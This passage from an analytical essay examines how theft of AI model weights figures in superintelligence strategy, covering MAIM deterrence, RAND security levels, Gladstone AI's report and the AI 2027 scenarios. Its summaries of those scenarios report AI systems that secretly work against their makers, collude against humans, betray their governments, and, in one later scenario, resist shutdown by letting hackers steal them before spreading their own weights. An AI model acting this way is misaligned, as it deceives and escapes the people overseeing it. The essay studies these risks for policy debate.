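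Alternatively, theft could be a real attack on a bid for dominance, because the victim no longer has the model to itself. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article defends the paper on these grounds, calling the theft of weights "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it reduces the gap in capabilities between states. The paper doesn't make this argument, but its premises support it. According to the paper, a state is threatened by the size of its rival's lead, and it can reduce that lead either by holding the rival back or by catching up.

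The line between espionage and theft is also less clear than the ladder suggests. MAIM can't work unless states know how close their rivals are to a recursion, and until the powers agree on inspections, they have to find out by spying. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could escape human control, doubts that spies could tell. David Abecassis, who wrote the essay, points out that even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same prediction from a distance.

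An intelligence service that got close enough to judge a company's progress would probably also learn a good deal about how the company trains its models, because an agent who can report that a new method works can often report the method too. The espionage at the bottom of the escalation ladder would then already expose algorithmic secrets, whose loss Aschenbrenner considered more urgent than the loss of weights. Superintelligence Strategy does not draw this conclusion, but training methods would be hard to keep secret under a regime that relies on deep mutual spying.

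### The case against superpower-proof security

Theft comes up again in the chapter on nonproliferation, where the main concern is theft by terrorists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat weights much as governments treat the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. A model that can help design a virus or attack a power grid must not reach people who would use it that way. China can be deterred because it has cities, an economy and AI projects to lose, but a terrorist group has none of these. All the great powers therefore share an interest in keeping dangerous models from such groups, even while they spy on one another.

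*Superintelligence Strategy* therefore gives protection against insiders and non-state attackers, at SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale, much higher priority than SL5. Reaching SL4 would still be an improvement, because a company at that level would withstand most everyday Chinese espionage and, according to the available estimates, none of the leading companies had reached it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call "superpower-proof" security implausible. Like RAND and Aschenbrenner, they expect it to take years of effort. They also argue that under strict security, American companies would lose many of their Chinese and other foreign researchers, who might not get a clearance or might not want to work under such conditions. Kannegieter also worried about shutting out foreign scientists, but Superintelligence Strategy presents the problem as one of national strength.

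Superintelligence Strategy adds that tight security would make escalation more likely. A state that can watch a rival's project, and quietly disrupt it if necessary, doesn't have to do anything drastic. If security prevents both, the state must either accept whatever the rival is building or attack openly.

Engineers might find cheaper ways to reach SL5, and a government might limit the loss of researchers by clearing foreigners quickly and fairly. The argument about escalation would hold even if SL5 were easy to reach and drove no researchers away. It would also apply to China, because Americans would want to be able to see into Chinese projects. Anyone who accepts the argument has to regard some insecurity as useful, whereas Aschenbrenner holds that every unguarded secret helps Beijing.

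But the argument is stronger against secrecy in general than against protecting weights. A company could make its weights almost impossible to copy while its power supply, cooling and chip deliveries stayed as exposed as before. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the biggest data centres give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A rival that could no longer steal weights could therefore still do great damage. But some of these attacks are higher on the escalation ladder, so the rival would have to start with something more dangerous.

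Inspections might solve part of the problem. If inspectors could confirm that a data centre was not running thousands of automated researchers, a rival would have less need of spies, and the owner could protect the weights without keeping rivals from knowing what the data centre was doing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend research into this kind of verification. They don't discuss whether it would resolve their objection to strong protection for weights, but it seems that it largely would.

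### Why publishing dangerous weights may be worse than losing them to a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that publishing the weights of a dangerous model may do more harm than losing them to a rival power. If a great power steals the model, one more government has it, and other governments can threaten that government. Publishing the weights gives the model to everybody, including groups that nobody can deter, and the developer can't take it back.

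This is nearly the reverse of Zuckerberg's argument. He expected theft and concluded that America might as well publish its models. *Superintelligence Strategy* also expects theft by superpowers, but it considers how many actors end up with the model and what kind of actors they are. Zuckerberg was writing about Llama 3.1, which few people considered a weapon, while *Superintelligence Strategy* is about models that could help someone cause mass casualties. The two positions are compatible if a government can tell in time which kind of model it is dealing with.

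A theft between states could still help terrorists, though, because the model then has two owners and the second may guard it badly. If each owner has, say, a 10 per cent chance of losing the model to terrorists in a given year, independently of the other, the chance that terrorists get it from at least one of them rises from 10 to 19 per cent. That is far better than the certainty that comes with publication, but tolerating theft by states still weakens the effort to stop everyone else.

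It may also become harder to keep security at a level that stops terrorists but lets superpowers in. If AI gives criminal groups the hacking skills of an intelligence service, a company that wants to stop those groups will need defences that also stop the service, whatever the effect on deterrence.

### Theft leaves the leader's project running

Sabotage and theft both narrow the gap between two states, but by different amounts and for different lengths of time. A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on the thief's chips.

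Suppose the United States has just started a recursion, and China is six months behind and still relies on human researchers. The American systems make as much progress in one month as people used to make in a year. China has a fifth as many chips, so a stolen copy of the American model would let it make a fifth of a year's progress each month. The table shows what happens over three months.

| What China does | American progress | Chinese progress | Gap after three months |
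|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 years | 3 months | US ahead by 3 years and 3 months |
| Steals the model at the start | 3 years | About 7 months | US ahead by about 2 years and 5 months |
| Halts the American project for all three months | None | 3 months | US ahead by 3 months |
| Steals the model, then halts the American project | None | About 7 months | China ahead by about 7 months |

In this example the theft hardly helps China, which catches up briefly and then falls behind again because it has fewer chips. If it had as many as the United States, one theft would keep the two countries level for the whole period. Sabotage works better while it lasts, but the American systems pull away again once it ends. The example is also generous in assuming that a rival could halt the project for three months. MIRI argues that developers whose training run is disrupted can go back to an earlier saved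 version, and reports that in tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the two sides only slowed each other down with sabotage.

Theft does much less to reduce the danger that an AI system escapes control, which Superintelligence Strategy gives as one of two reasons to attack a rival's project. A state that disables the project removes that danger for a time, but one that copies the model leaves the original in place and adds a second project, which it will probably run in a hurry. If the Chinese leadership mainly feared that American researchers would lose control of their AI, it would make no sense to steal it.

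A secret theft also fails as a warning. The escalation ladder is supposed to show the leading country that a rival is worried and might go further, but a government that hasn't noticed the theft will carry on as though it still had the model to itself. If it finds out, it might slow down because it can no longer hope for a monopoly, but it could just as well improve its security and speed up.

Whether the threat of theft could deter the leading state depends on why it wants superintelligence. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that even a threat of sabotage may not deter a state from building superintelligence, since it would lose about as much by giving up the project as by having it destroyed. The threat of theft is weaker still, because the victim keeps its model. A government that wanted superintelligence to cure diseases or raise incomes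 would lose little if China had it too, but one that wanted to dominate China would lose the advantage it sought, provided that China had the chips to use the stolen model.

So the label "sabotage" fits in one respect. A thief who has plenty of chips and acts at the right time can defeat a bid for dominance, the threat that Superintelligence Strategy emphasises most. But theft does nothing to stop dangerous research.

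### Does a stolen copy steady the balance?

Wildeford and Delaney, who work on AI policy at the think tank IAPS, use theft to argue against one of MAIM's premises. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest, which gives its rivals a reason to attack before it gets there. Wildeford and Delaney reply that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, and that this could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. They estimate that China is only about six months behind in any case. If China can stay that close, the United States can't dominate it, and China has no need to risk a war.

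Delaney develops the point in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 essay he wrote alone, which reviews the debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI) and MAIM. He lists the ability to steal weights "deep into the intelligence explosion" among the reasons China might not attack American projects at all. His list of possible attacks, which runs from cyberattacks on training runs to nuclear explosions high above the United States, doesn't include theft. Theft also couldn't meet his test for a real attack campaign, which must delay American AI by at least six months, because theft causes no delay.

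In the paper's drawing, a state that wants to stop a rival might steal its weights as one step towards stronger measures. Delaney suggests in his review that a state that can steal the weights may not need stronger measures, and his version fits the thief's incentives better. A government that expected to copy every American advance would want the Americans to keep going and pay for the research. It would hesitate to damage a project it was benefiting from, and its threats to do so would be less believable.

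Delaney gives rough odds of 70 per cent that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, 60 per cent that it then attacks effectively, and 60 per cent that the United States then backs down. Together these give about 25 per cent. He doesn't say how much the prospect of theft lowers the figures. If it cut the chance of an effective attack from 60 to 40 per cent, for example, the total would fall to about 17 per cent. He also notes that China's shortage of chips might keep it from competing even if it had the same models, which would push the odds back up.

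Hendrycks and Khoja write that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or of stealing their best models. This implies, though neither says so, that a company makes war slightly more likely if nobody can steal its weights. Russia is an awkward example, because it has few of the chips it would need to keep up with its rivals even if it stole a model. It might still use the model for hacking or weapons research, but it would fall further behind each month, so being able to steal models would do little to reassure a Russian government that understood this.

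There are also good reasons to expect a theft to unsettle the balance. The thief may start a recursion of its own, which would cause the hurried race that Aschenbrenner feared. A country that discovered the theft might sabotage the thief's project before it could use the copy, and other countries would have two projects to worry about instead of one.

Even a failed theft could be dangerous. Defenders who found a foreign service inside a data centre's systems during a recursion might not know whether it had come to copy the model or to wreck it. They would have every reason to assume sabotage and respond accordingly. This is an inference from how the ladder works, but it is a serious weakness in a scheme that relies on each side interpreting the other's actions correctly.

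Which effect is stronger probably depends on when the theft happens and how many chips the thief has. Before a recursion begins, a stolen model gives the thief a better product and perhaps a few months' progress. That makes a surprise bid for dominance less likely to work but changes little else. During a recursion, theft keeps the peace only if both sides know the thief has enough chips to stay close. If the thief has too few, it gains a dangerous research programme but still falls behind, so it has as much reason as before to consider sabotage.

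In a figure elsewhere in the paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* favors having several "responsible states" hold the weights of powerful models. Theft would produce something close to this if the thief counted as responsible. But governments that share a model by agreement can settle who runs it, how they guard it and what they won't do with it. A thief has made no such commitments, and the victim may not even know that someone else has the weights.

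### When strong security looks like preparation for an attack

In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja go further than the original case against superpower-proof security. They call security at most companies "remarkably lax" and say this helps make deterrence possible, because well-resourced states can reach what they need. They argue that proper defences would take so much time and money that the company, or its country, would become less competitive. They advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state does so anyway, refuses to be open and ignores milder attacks, they say others will have "ample confirmation" that its intentions are hostile.

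Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thinks a country with a secure lead can be careful, so security improves safety. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the rival to see the secure lead itself as the threat. The underlying disagreement is about whether the rest of the world would believe that the leader will use its advantage gently. Hendrycks and Khoja say that American assurances would not comfort Russia, for one, and that is hard to dispute.

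Even so, security is a poor signal of hostility. A company also needs to protect its models from criminals, commercial rivals and the terrorists the paper warns about. From outside, SL4 and SL5 may look much the same. A Chinese analyst who saw an American company vet its staff and isolate its servers would have to guess whether it was preparing for dominance or following Hendrycks's advice. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that the powers should talk to each other and allow inspections, and that a state which did both could explain its defences. But the two governments have no such inspections now, and most of the defences a company could build would be in place before any began.

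According to Delaney, someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want companies to pursue security level 5, because lower security lets rivals see what is happening and makes cyberattacks effective enough that nobody needs missiles. Someone who prefers the race should want fortified data centres, training spread over several sites and a public promise to retaliate. Delaney endorses neither set of policies. He and Wildeford had earlier called the fortified approach risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreements on what would provoke an attack.

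This debate is little help to a company deciding how much to spend on security. If the theory behind MAIM is right, the whole world would benefit, but the company would bear the losses from lax security itself. Chief executives are therefore unlikely to leave their models poorly protected for the sake of strategic stability. If American companies remain easy to steal from, the cost and inconvenience of security will explain it far better than deterrence theory.

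### Gladstone AI asks how to secure a national project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published a month after *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes what it would take to keep an American project safe from China. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, whose description of the companies' security Arnold later quoted. A commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The brothers spent a year studying whether one could work and interviewed more than a hundred people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers, former special forces soldiers and builders of data centres.

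They conclude that all the leading American companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", and probably penetrated by other powers too. During an earlier investigation, which ran from 2022 to early 2024, employees had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher said people at his company joked that it must be the leading Chinese AI lab because China was spying on it so thoroughly. If the employees were right, the kind of theft that Aschenbrenner feared and *AI 2027* dramatises had already happened several times, though with much weaker models.

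The claim is hard to assess because the employees are anonymous, and researchers who worry about security don't necessarily know what a foreign intelligence service has taken. The brothers support the claim with cases that anyone can check: attempts to trick OpenAI staff into opening malicious messages, a stolen Microsoft key that gave access to customers' data, and the former Google engineer whose espionage convictions a judge has since thrown out. None of these cases shows that a state has a leading model's weights. Gladstone AI's sources may know things that the public doesn't, but readers can't tell whether those sources are repeating rumours.

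Harris and Harris also describe how China could combine theft and sabotage. National security professionals told them it was a very real possibility that China would wait until an American company was noticeably close to superintelligence, steal what it needed to reproduce the work, sabotage the company's further progress in a way it could deny, and give the stolen technology to its own leading companies to finish. This plan corresponds to the fourth row of the table above, where the thief ends up ahead even though it has far fewer chips.

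The plan is a problem for anyone who hopes that theft will stabilize the balance of power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see sabotage as a way to prevent a monopoly, but in the Gladstone version China uses it to gain one. China would have to be confident that it could hold back the American project, and MIRI's doubts about sabotage apply here as much as to MAIM. The United States would also have a strong reason to sabotage the Chinese project in return. But China might need to hold the American project back for only a few months, and the United States might not know during that time that it was under attack.

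The two texts take much the same view of the companies' weakness but draw opposite conclusions about a national project. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that one would be a mistake because rivals would easily find and wreck its data centres, many of the best researchers would fail to get a clearance, and the effort to keep out a superpower would slow American AI down. Harris and Harris accept that such a project would be expensive, disruptive and politically difficult, but they think it would be far worse if China built superintelligence first. Their project would need new data centres designed to be secure from the start, because essential infrastructure takes years to replace and nobody can add this kind of protection later.

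The brothers admit that the United States would begin from a bad position. Key components of American data centres come from China, and factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. A large share of the researchers at the leading companies are Chinese nationals, and the brothers say that the Chinese state pressures people, including American citizens, through family and financial ties. Replacing the suppliers would take years, but many people in Silicon Valley thought that AI would be able to automate most software engineering within a year. The brothers therefore suggest that the country may have to start building a secure data centre within months, before it knows whether it will need one.

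Besides securing the project, Harris and Harris want it to be part of an offensive intelligence effort that disrupts similar projects abroad. The United States would sabotage its rivals while making itself as hard to sabotage as possible, and would use each new AI capability to gain more time. By the reasoning of MAIM, this is about the most provocative thing a government could do. China would see a fortified, secret project whose owner was attacking everyone else's, and would have strong reason to strike before it was finished.

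The brothers could answer that China is already spying and will sabotage American projects whether or not the United States shows restraint. They write that until the companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". They add that American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies, so China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington does. If so, the mutual visibility on which MAIM depends is lopsided, because China can watch American projects closely while the American government may struggle to see even the projects in its own country.

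## April 2025: AI 2027 makes the theft a dated event

In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in April 2025, China steals an American model in February 2027. Theft was among the things that Harris and Harris, writing the same month, said China might do to an American project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worked on the forecast with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

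AI 2027 is meant to predict events accurately, not to recommend anything. When it was published, its authors thought 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They consider the forecast much better grounded through the end of 2026 than after it, so the theft, which comes later, is in the less well-grounded part.

### China has one chance and must choose when to use it

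In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain starts 2026 by using its model Agent-1 to make its research 50 per cent faster. Until then, the worst a thief could do was learn OpenBrain's training methods. Now, if China stole Agent-1's weights, its research would speed up by nearly 50 per cent. OpenBrain guards the weights at about SL2 on RAND's security scale and reaches SL3 by the middle of the year.

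That summer the Chinese leadership commits to AI. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The government starts merging the country's AI research under DeepCent and sends most new chips to a huge data centre beside a nuclear power station. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's training methods all the time. The weights are much harder to get, and the intelligence services think they can steal them perhaps once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They can take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it.

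China's leaders seem to have been right to wait, judging by the numbers in *AI 2027*, though it doesn't show how they decide. In the security supplement, Dean has China's own models speeding up its research by half by December 2026, as much as Agent-1 did for OpenBrain early that year. A copy of Agent-1 stolen in the summer would therefore have gained China at most about three months of research before its own models caught up. Agent-2, which triples the pace of research, could gain it as much in two months. The timing is still unlucky, because OpenBrain has the much better Agent-3 in March 2027, a month after the theft. Russia also wants to steal Agent-2 but waits too long and fails to get it.

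The dilemma disappears if a thief can steal more than once, because a government that expected several chances would steal each model as it appeared. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, Banerjee considers the possibility that attackers have only one chance, but he wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard.

In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the American government. Officials care most about its hacking. It is almost as good as the best human hacker, and thousands of copies can run at once. Somebody suggests nationalising the company, but the President's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it, and he settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's defence contract. China steals the model before the new terms can make a difference. One of OpenBrain's AI agents notices the theft early one morning, and the company tells the White House.

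The government then places military and intelligence staff in OpenBrain's security team to prevent another theft. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. These do no serious damage because China has already moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power to the new site and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. Dean estimates that American sabotage slows DeepCent's research by 3 per cent in April and by 40 per cent in December, when OpenBrain's AI is far better at hacking.

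Aschenbrenner wanted the state to take over security to prevent theft. In *AI 2027*, the state steps in because of a theft, and it still leaves the company in private hands. This order of events seems more believable, because governments are reluctant to pay for protection against a loss they haven't yet suffered.

### The stolen model settles very little

Dean measures research speed with a multiplier, which is the number of months people would need without AI to make the progress in training methods that a company makes in one month with help from its AI.

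| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | OpenBrain's speed relative to DeepCent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 times |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 times |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 times |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 times |

Two months after the theft, DeepCent's research is almost as fast as OpenBrain's. By August it is about half as fast, mainly because DeepCent has too few chips. China then has 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent and all American companies together have 70 per cent. The stolen model sped up DeepCent's research, but OpenBrain immediately replaced that model with a successor and could run more copies of the new one.

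DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain shrinks from six months in the previous summer to two in August, but measured in ordinary research progress, China is much further behind than before it stole anything. Six months at Agent-1's pace amounts to about nine months of ordinary progress. OpenBrain's research multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so a two-month lag amounts to somewhere between 20 and 50 months.

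Training methods keep leaking after OpenBrain secures its weights. The government requires security clearances for everyone working on the models, and OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect politics and employees whose safety concerns might lead them to leak information. One spy, who isn't Chinese, remains until August, when investigators catch this person by wiretapping employees. By then Beijing has the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. Once the spy is caught, DeepCent has to train its own models.

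In Beijing that month, the doves argue for trying harder to steal the weights again, while the hawks argue for moving against Taiwan, whose factories make most of America's AI chips. Delaney later suggested that a state able to steal its rival's models may not need to attack the rival's projects. *AI 2027* shows the converse, with violent options gaining support as theft, the peaceful option, gets harder.

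The theft's largest effect is on American caution. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned (it pursues goals its makers never intended) and is secretly working against them. The team wants to stop using it. Its opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The theft narrowed that gap, and a bigger one would have weakened their reply. Aschenbrenner expected theft to do harm in this way, by leaving the leader ahead but feeling unable to pause. A bigger gap might not have changed anyone's mind, though, because OpenBrain's leaders also had money and power at stake.

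### In both endings the Chinese system turns on China

AI 2027 splits into alternative endings in October 2027, when a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to continue with Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. By November, DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could soon overthrow his government, and his own experts have persuaded him that misaligned AI is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but the US President refuses because America is winning.

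In 2028 DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, secretly makes a deal with OpenBrain's Agent-5 against the humans on both sides. A year later the two governments agree to replace both systems with Consensus-1, which they design jointly and believe will serve everybody, but it serves the two AIs it replaced and kills almost everyone in 2030.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a weaker system whose reasoning people can read, so it loses its lead, and by December DeepCent has caught up. But the President has already made OpenBrain's American competitors sell it most of their computing power, which gives it half the world's total and about five times as much as China has. This lets OpenBrain slowly pull ahead again, and in February 2028 its multiplier is 200 against DeepCent's 150.

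DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned, as Agent-4 was, but can't slow down without falling behind. The leadership picks a quick fix that looks good to everyone in the room but doesn't work. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China to the American system in return for a share of the resources of space. Two years later China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup brings down the Communist Party.

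The theft helps keep China in the race long enough to build a system it can't control. AI 2027 describes the stolen model, Agent-2, as mostly aligned. The problem arises later, when DeepCent trains more capable models in a hurry. That outcome depends on Kokotajlo and his co-authors' view that it is hard to make an AI share its makers' goals. If it were easy, the same theft would have left China with an obedient system a few months behind the best, and considerable bargaining power.

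Secrecy also does some harm in the slowdown ending. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. After one theft, they have little reason to believe that a rival wants access to their model to help them.

### How Dean supports the theft

Dean's supplement provides most of the evidence for this part of the plot. He applies RAND's five levels to weights and secrets separately and gives each a stricter definition. A company reaches a given level for weights if it would have a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its best model within two months. To reach that level for secrets, it must have the same chance of stopping that attacker from getting more than one of the ten most valuable kilobytes of the past month's findings.

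| Date | OpenBrain, weights | OpenBrain, secrets | DeepCent, weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| December 2025 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| December 2026 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| April 2027 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| August 2027 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| December 2027 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

So at the time of the theft, OpenBrain's security is somewhere above level 3, which could stop a criminal gang but not a serious effort by a leading state. Once China decides to make that effort, its success is unsurprising. The scenario's more doubtful assumptions are that China would choose that moment and would succeed only once.

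The scenario's single theft depends heavily on the two-month limit in Dean's definition. In May 2027 American officials are satisfied that the weights are safe, although OpenBrain is still roughly at level 4. According to a footnote, OpenBrain has restricted how fast data can leave its data centres, so a similar theft would now take over three months. A top-priority Chinese operation might still work, but American intelligence expects to see the preparations. During an intelligence explosion, a three-month delay protects the model nearly as well as preventing theft entirely, because the model is out of date before the thief has all of it. The same defences would achieve much less if AI progress were slower.

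Secrets are harder to guard. Dean starts by assuming that 0.5 per cent of the employees with access to OpenBrain's most important secrets are leaking them to China, which he considers roughly consistent with the share of spies in the Manhattan Project. In his forecast, this rises to 1 per cent, or 20 people out of 2,000, by the end of 2026. By August 2027, AI does most of the research, so OpenBrain can limit access to 200 people, one of whom is compromised. His table gives December 2027 as the date OpenBrain reaches level 5 for secrets, but his text gives 2028.

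Dean allows about twelve months for both countries to raise the security of their model weights from level 3 to level 5. This is far shorter than RAND's guess of about five years for the missing measures, and the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also gives five years of research as a possibility. Dean assumes a top-priority government effort and AI systems that are superhuman at security. He also draws on a poll of ten people, who gave a 33 per cent chance that the American government would reach level 5 within six months of learning that China had stolen a model that was very good at hacking. From this he concluded that it would take twelve months.

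The figure of 33 per cent for six months is weak evidence about twelve, and the respondents had to guess at both the politics and the engineering. If five years is closer to the truth, OpenBrain is still well short of level 5 when it builds Agent-4, and the plot depends on delay and early warning to keep China out.

### What the polls measure

Dean's larger poll comes from a workshop on AI security in Berkeley in November 2024, where 27 of 30 participants answered. Of these, 78 per cent agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model's weights from an American company before 2030, 15 per cent were neutral and 7 per cent disagreed. The 78 per cent is the share of respondents who agreed, not the probability of theft, since someone who put the chance at 55 per cent and someone who put it at 99 per cent could both agree. The question also covered theft by any state at any time before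 2030, not specifically in February 2027.

Sixty-three per cent agreed that no company would achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. Only 22 per cent thought that a government spending more than $100 billion could bring a whole AI project to SL5 in under six months, and 56 per cent disagreed. These answers support Aschenbrenner's claim that companies can't provide this security alone, and suggest that leaving the work until the last moment would be risky.

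Even a random sample of 27 people would leave a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way on the 78 per cent. This sample was not random, and people who go to a workshop on AI security probably worry about it more than most, though they may also know more about it. The result is good evidence that specialists of this kind expect a theft, but weaker evidence that one will happen.

In January 2025 Dean polled ten people online. They gave a 51 per cent chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if officials had selected the researchers to avoid this, and about 32 per cent for a Chinese project. They also gave a 47 per cent chance that Washington would learn of a theft in 2027 within a month. Dean raised that figure somewhat because the government in the scenario is already paying close attention. In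 the plot OpenBrain notices the theft almost immediately, though on the poll's odds an undetected theft was at least as likely. Everything that follows, from the new security staff to the failed retaliation, depends on that early detection.

### The schedule so far

Dean expected the leading American companies to stay at level 2 for weights through 2025 and to reach level 3 in 2026. Thiergart and *Closing the AI Security Gap* give broadly similar estimates, but no independent auditor has confirmed them, and Dean requires a 95 per cent chance of success, which is a stricter test than an outsider's general impression. Level 3 is also meant to cover insiders, and the misuse of a contractor's access at Anthropic in April 2026 is a reason to doubt that companies are protected against them.

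The schedule's predictions about China have been less accurate. Dean predicted that around mid-2026 China would start to unify its AI companies into one national project and protect it against American sabotage. In September 2026 American agencies were still accusing six separate Chinese companies of distillation, which does not occur in the plot of *AI 2027*. A merger could be under way in secret, but there is no public sign of the national project that steals Agent-2 in the story.

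No theft of a leading model's weights is publicly known, which is consistent with AI 2027, where none happens before February 2027. If that month passes without a known theft, it will be only weak evidence against the forecast. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 because the model can speed up research, so if such a model arrives later, the theft should too. In July 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors made their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers a year and a half later. A later date would give companies more time to improve their security, but it would also give China more time to prepare the theft.

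### The second theft was a toss-up

Some readers asked why China would stop after stealing Agent-2 if it had spies inside OpenBrain and one of the world's best intelligence services. One of the scenario's authors replied that the theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was also very plausible and had been a toss-up when the group wrote the story.

The author remembered two main reasons for leaving out another theft. OpenBrain and the government could quickly make one much harder and slower to prepare, and China had less to gain because it was only two or three months behind. The author also conceded that the group had explored sabotage less than it might have. The group assumed that attacks on the two projects would roughly cancel out, and events could have gone very differently if attackers had the advantage.

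The argument about China's small lag is the weaker of the two. Given the multipliers, DeepCent's two-month lag in August 2027 is equivalent to years of ordinary research, so China would gain a great deal by stealing Agent-4. One person who commented on a draft of the scenario now expects that China would have stolen again. He thinks future models may be smaller than AI 2027 assumes, which would make limits on outgoing data less effective.

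If the chance of a second theft was about 50 per cent, a single plot could not show that. A reader who treats the scenario as a forecast will mistake an even chance for a confident prediction that China steals exactly once. Readers could make the same mistake about the theft that is in the story, because its date and details make it seem certain. AI 2027 gives no odds for that theft outside the plot, and the closest thing to them is the Berkeley poll.

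In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a list on Astral Codex Ten of what he learned from the project, Alexander discusses hacking as the first AI skill to alarm governments, and the danger that China might do something drastic if America were on track to reach superintelligence three months before it. He doesn't mention weight theft. He also says the supplements turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a contribution to debate backed by research. That is a fair description of how the project handles theft, because the plot illustrates the claim and Dean's supplement argues for it.

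### Later scenarios from the same group

In early 2026 AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario that shows how much could depend on a second theft. It keeps most of *AI 2027*'s timeline. The two main changes are that OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind, and that Agent-4 resists when it expects its makers to shut it down.

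In this scenario, China steals Agent-2 in early 2027, as it does in *AI 2027*, and DeepCent adapts the model under the name Deep-1. The White House again sends in security staff, this time to all three American companies. They comply with the new rules but put speed first, because any company that slows down will lose to the other two. Competition among the American companies thus weakens their security against China, a problem that hardly arises in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain is months ahead of its American rivals.

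In September Agent-4 concludes that OpenBrain may soon discover its real goals. It could copy itself out of the company, but it would then have little computing power, no allies and no excuse if caught. Chinese theft attempts are common, and Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work, so it instead lets the next attempt succeed. Nobody in America notices, and the Chinese hackers don't know they had help.

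This plot has elements of both weight theft and self-exfiltration. A human intelligence service acting on orders steals the model, but the model chose to leave and picked its new owner. Security measures that assume a loyal defender and a hostile outsider would fail here, because the defender is on the thief's side. In *AI 2027*, American intelligence agencies already worry that a rogue AI might ally with a foreign power. In the new scenario, this happens through a theft.

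The second theft, unlike the first, also helps put China ahead in the race. Inside DeepCent, Deep-1 and the stolen Agent-4 work together and share what they know. In late October the American government orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 after tests suggest that it is probably misaligned. By early November the United States, still unaware of the theft, is behind China for the first time. The theft matters far more because the United States has given up its own copy of the model for the sake of safety.

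China also freezes its copies of Agent-4, but only after Agent-4 has sent its weights to computers around the world. On 5 November it publishes them for anyone to download and offers its help to dozens of governments. According to a reader's comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a treaty-enforcing AI eventually limits Agent-4 to a quarter of the resources of space and Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, to half.

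Dean's 2025 estimates are a reason to treat this chain of events with caution. He gave DeepCent's best model a 2 per cent chance of being able to copy itself out in August 2027 and 10 per cent in December, partly because he expected DeepCent's security to be very strong. Agent-4 is more capable than the models he had in mind for DeepCent, so its chances would be better, but it also has to be present at the right moment and find a partner willing to cooperate. The scenario is most useful for showing that theft can be dangerous even when the thief gains little lasting control over what it stole.

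In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team moved from predicting the future to describing the one it wants. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would stretch development that might otherwise take a single year over perhaps a decade, with companies in several countries advancing slowly.

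On such a schedule, five years of work on SL5 could be finished well before superintelligence, whereas *AI 2027* has to compress that work into twelve months with the help of superhuman AI. A country that stole a model would also find it harder to start its own intelligence explosion if inspectors were watching its biggest data centres. But the deal would make theft by outsiders more worrying, because a government or group that had not signed it could take the best model and ignore the agreed pace, as far as its chips allowed.

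## 2025 and early 2026: scenarios in which no state steals the model

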